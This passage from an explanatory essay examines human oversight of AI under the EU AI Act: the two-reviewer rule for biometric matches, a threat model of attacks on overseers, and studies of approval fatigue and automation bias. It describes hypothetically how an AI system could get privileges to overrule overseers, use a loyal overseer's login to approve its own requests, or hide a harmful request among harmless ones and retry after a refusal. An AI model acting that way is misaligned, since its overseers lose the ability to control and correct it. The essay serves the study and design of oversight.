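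*Recital 73*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, explains the clause. It allows both people to come from the same organisation, and one of them can be the person operating the system. Recitals help courts interpret a law but aren't binding. A court could still decide that "separately" means each person must reach a verdict before seeing the other's. The European Commission has to publish guidelines on applying Article 14, which could settle the question.

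A second reviewer may catch far fewer errors after seeing the first one's answer. Suppose a system produces 100 wrong matches a year, and each reviewer, working alone, mistakenly confirms 20% of them. One reviewer would let 20 through, and two independent reviewers would let four through. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and agrees with 80% of the mistakes, 16 get through, so the second reviewer prevents four errors instead of 16.

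Hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second would not make the two fully independent. Face recognition systems search for similar faces, so a wrong match is likely to look like the person in the picture, and that resemblance can mislead both reviewers even if they never speak to each other.

Recital 73 also says the check should not cause "unnecessary burden or delays", and that it could be enough for the system to record both verifications automatically. Such a record helps, but like the signatures on the Pentagon's old destruction certificates, it doesn't prove that anyone looked. An inspector could learn more from the times in the log. If the second confirmation usually arrives two seconds after the first, the second reviewer is probably not looking. Deployers must generally keep these logs for at least six months.

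The law also allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum, but only where the two-person requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. These exceptions cover the uses in which a wrong match could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

Police generally need permission to search recorded footage for a particular suspect, either beforehand or within 48 hours. It must come from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to review by a court. Police also can't rely solely on the system's output to make a decision that harms someone legally. But the permission is for running the search, so it doesn't provide a second check of the match. And police might be able to argue that a decision didn't rest solely on the output if one officer agreed with it.

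### Oversight as a target

Article 14 is mainly about giving overseers the means to do their job. In their September 2025 threat model, Ditz and colleagues considered how someone might attack the overseers themselves. They treated human oversight as a computer application, mapped who sends information and instructions to whom, and then went through six standard kinds of attack, such as using a stolen identity or blocking access to a service.

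They judged each attack partly by how it affected the four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research by Sterz and colleagues. The table lists those conditions next to the closest requirements in the AI Act.

| Condition | Examples of what can break it | Nearest requirement in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system and of what an intervention will do | Someone secretly changes how the model behaves | Understanding the system, interpreting its output, training |
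| Power to intervene | An attack cuts off the overseers' network, or the AI system gains enough privileges to overrule them | Ability to override and stop, authority |
| Self-control | Threats, fatigue, or an attacker who uses an overseer's login | Awareness of automation bias, support |
| Fitting intentions | Bribery, a malicious recruit, or poor working conditions that destroy motivation | None |

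The empty cell in the last row is the legal gap that matters most for insider threats. The Act requires overseers to be able to do the job, but it doesn't require anyone to check whether they want to do it.

Bribery and coercion break different conditions. A bribed overseer still understands the system and controls their own actions, but acts for the briber. A coerced overseer may want to do the job properly while somebody else dictates what they do. This affects which defences will work, because someone under threat might use a safe way to raise the alarm, whereas someone who has accepted a bribe has a strong reason to avoid it.

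Ditz and colleagues recommend training overseers to recognise manipulation, with exercises such as simulated phishing emails. They also want procedures for reporting threats, secure channels for whistleblowers, and rules requiring staff to disclose conflicts of interest. Their technical measures include encryption, software that detects intruders, and independent teams that attack the system to find its weaknesses.

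They also warn that overseers who can alter log files can hide what they did. An organisation should therefore keep those files out of reach of both the overseers and the AI system. Screening staff would not prevent an AI agent from getting hold of a loyal overseer's login and approving its own requests, and the log would show that overseer's name.

A system's operator can be a poor choice for one of the two checkers, because the operator may have a reason not to report its mistakes. Ditz and colleagues give the example of an eye doctor who uses an AI system to help with diagnoses and is also supposed to oversee it. If reporting the system's mistake would reveal the doctor's own, the doctor has a reason to stay quiet. They recommend dividing oversight among several parties in such cases. Similarly, a security guard who ran a face search because he suspected a customer of shoplifting has a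 reason to confirm the match, since rejecting it could show that his suspicion was wrong.

The paper's general list of defences includes neither background checks nor a two-person rule, though the paper describes the list as a minimum. The analysis is also theoretical. It identifies ways oversight could fail but leaves organisations to estimate how often each failure would happen in their own systems.

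### Approval by habit

There are published figures on fatigue, at least among people who use programming agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, compared with 93% in the company's earlier post. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole task, so they don't agree to everything, although they may reject a plan because of taste rather than safety.

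By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a permission request, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

To measure how often people miss a dangerous request, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for what the testers thought was an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

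The study supported a product decision, since Anthropic was about to make automated approval the default. The testers might have been more careful with their own code than in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage anything they cared about. Part of the decline during a session could also reflect a change in who was still being tested, if people who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 requests.

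Still, the decline fits what other researchers suspect. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of programmers, hypothesizes that they review requests less closely as the number in a session grows. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that scrutiny depends on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. They also warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because the user may only be tired. Software that learned from a tired user's approvals would perpetuate the inattention.

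Approval requests are often hard to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, with little explanation. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had allowed actions automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative. Even a careful user may approve a short command that looks routine but starts a destructive script.

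Writing the rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared such rules with automated review and with approving each action separately. Salerno and colleagues report that among 113 people supervising a simulated day of an agent's work, the users' own rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent asked.

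### How a harmful request passes without a traitor

Suppose an AI system sends one harmful request among hundreds of harmless ones. The reviewer has approved every earlier request that day, and nothing bad has happened. Approving takes one click, but refusing means stopping to investigate. If the reviewer performs like Anthropic's testers, there is an 86% chance they will approve the harmful request. Nobody has bribed, threatened or persuaded the reviewer, and a background check would find nothing.

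If 1 reviewer in 10,000 were willing to help the system knowingly, the request would have a 0.01% chance of reaching such a person. On these figures, inattention is more than 8,000 times as likely as disloyalty to let the request through. Bribery remains the greater danger when the request is so obviously wrong that even a tired reviewer would stop it, or when the system needs sustained help.

The system can also try again. If a refusal only blocks the command, two attempts have a 98% chance of at least one approval. An investigation after the first refusal would keep the chance at 86%. That is still high, so most of the protection has to come from better review or from reducing what one approval can release.

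### Automation bias among trained reviewers

People stop looking out of habit, but they can also look and still defer to the machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

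Screen design therefore matters for biometric matches. If a reviewer can confirm a match with one click but must write an explanation to reject it, the software encourages confirmation. Article 14's requirement that overseers remain aware of automation bias would do little about that, since a reviewer may know about the bias and still be short of time.

Other research is more encouraging about professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four studies that found no bias all tested experts on work that resembled their own, and similar studies that did find bias found much less of it. Trained face examiners may therefore do much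 better than the 13.6% of Anthropic's testers. But having a stake in the work doesn't prevent fatigue, and the nurses who double-checked medicines were also professionals.

### Why the number of overseers says little

The table shows how often at least one reviewer would catch a dangerous request if several had to approve it. It uses Anthropic's catch rates and generously assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent.

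| Reviewers who must all approve | Early in a session (17% each) | All testers (13.6% each) | After 50 or more requests (5% each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 14% | 5% |
| 2 | 31% | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 61% | 52% | 23% |
| 10 | 84% | 77% | 40% |

One fresh reviewer catches more than three tired reviewers, who together catch 14%. An organisation could therefore gain more by giving each reviewer fewer requests than by requiring more signatures.

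Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, about as many as 15 testers working independently would catch between them. It missed 116, and the testers caught six of those, so adding human review to the automated check would have raised the total from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 5% of the commands the software missed and 15% of those it blocked, which suggests that some commands were hard for both.

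An automated check doesn't get tired, and Anthropic found that it performed consistently throughout a session. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested was less common with automated approval (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%), though users may choose the two modes for different kinds of work. But the same check serves every user, so a request that gets past it at one company will probably get past it at others. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. They are more likely to do this well if the software has already handled routine requests.

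Regulators will have to decide what counts as effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive measurements of whether oversight works. A company could pass a checklist by appointing ten trained overseers and giving them a stop button, whether each of them examined five requests a day or clicked through 500.
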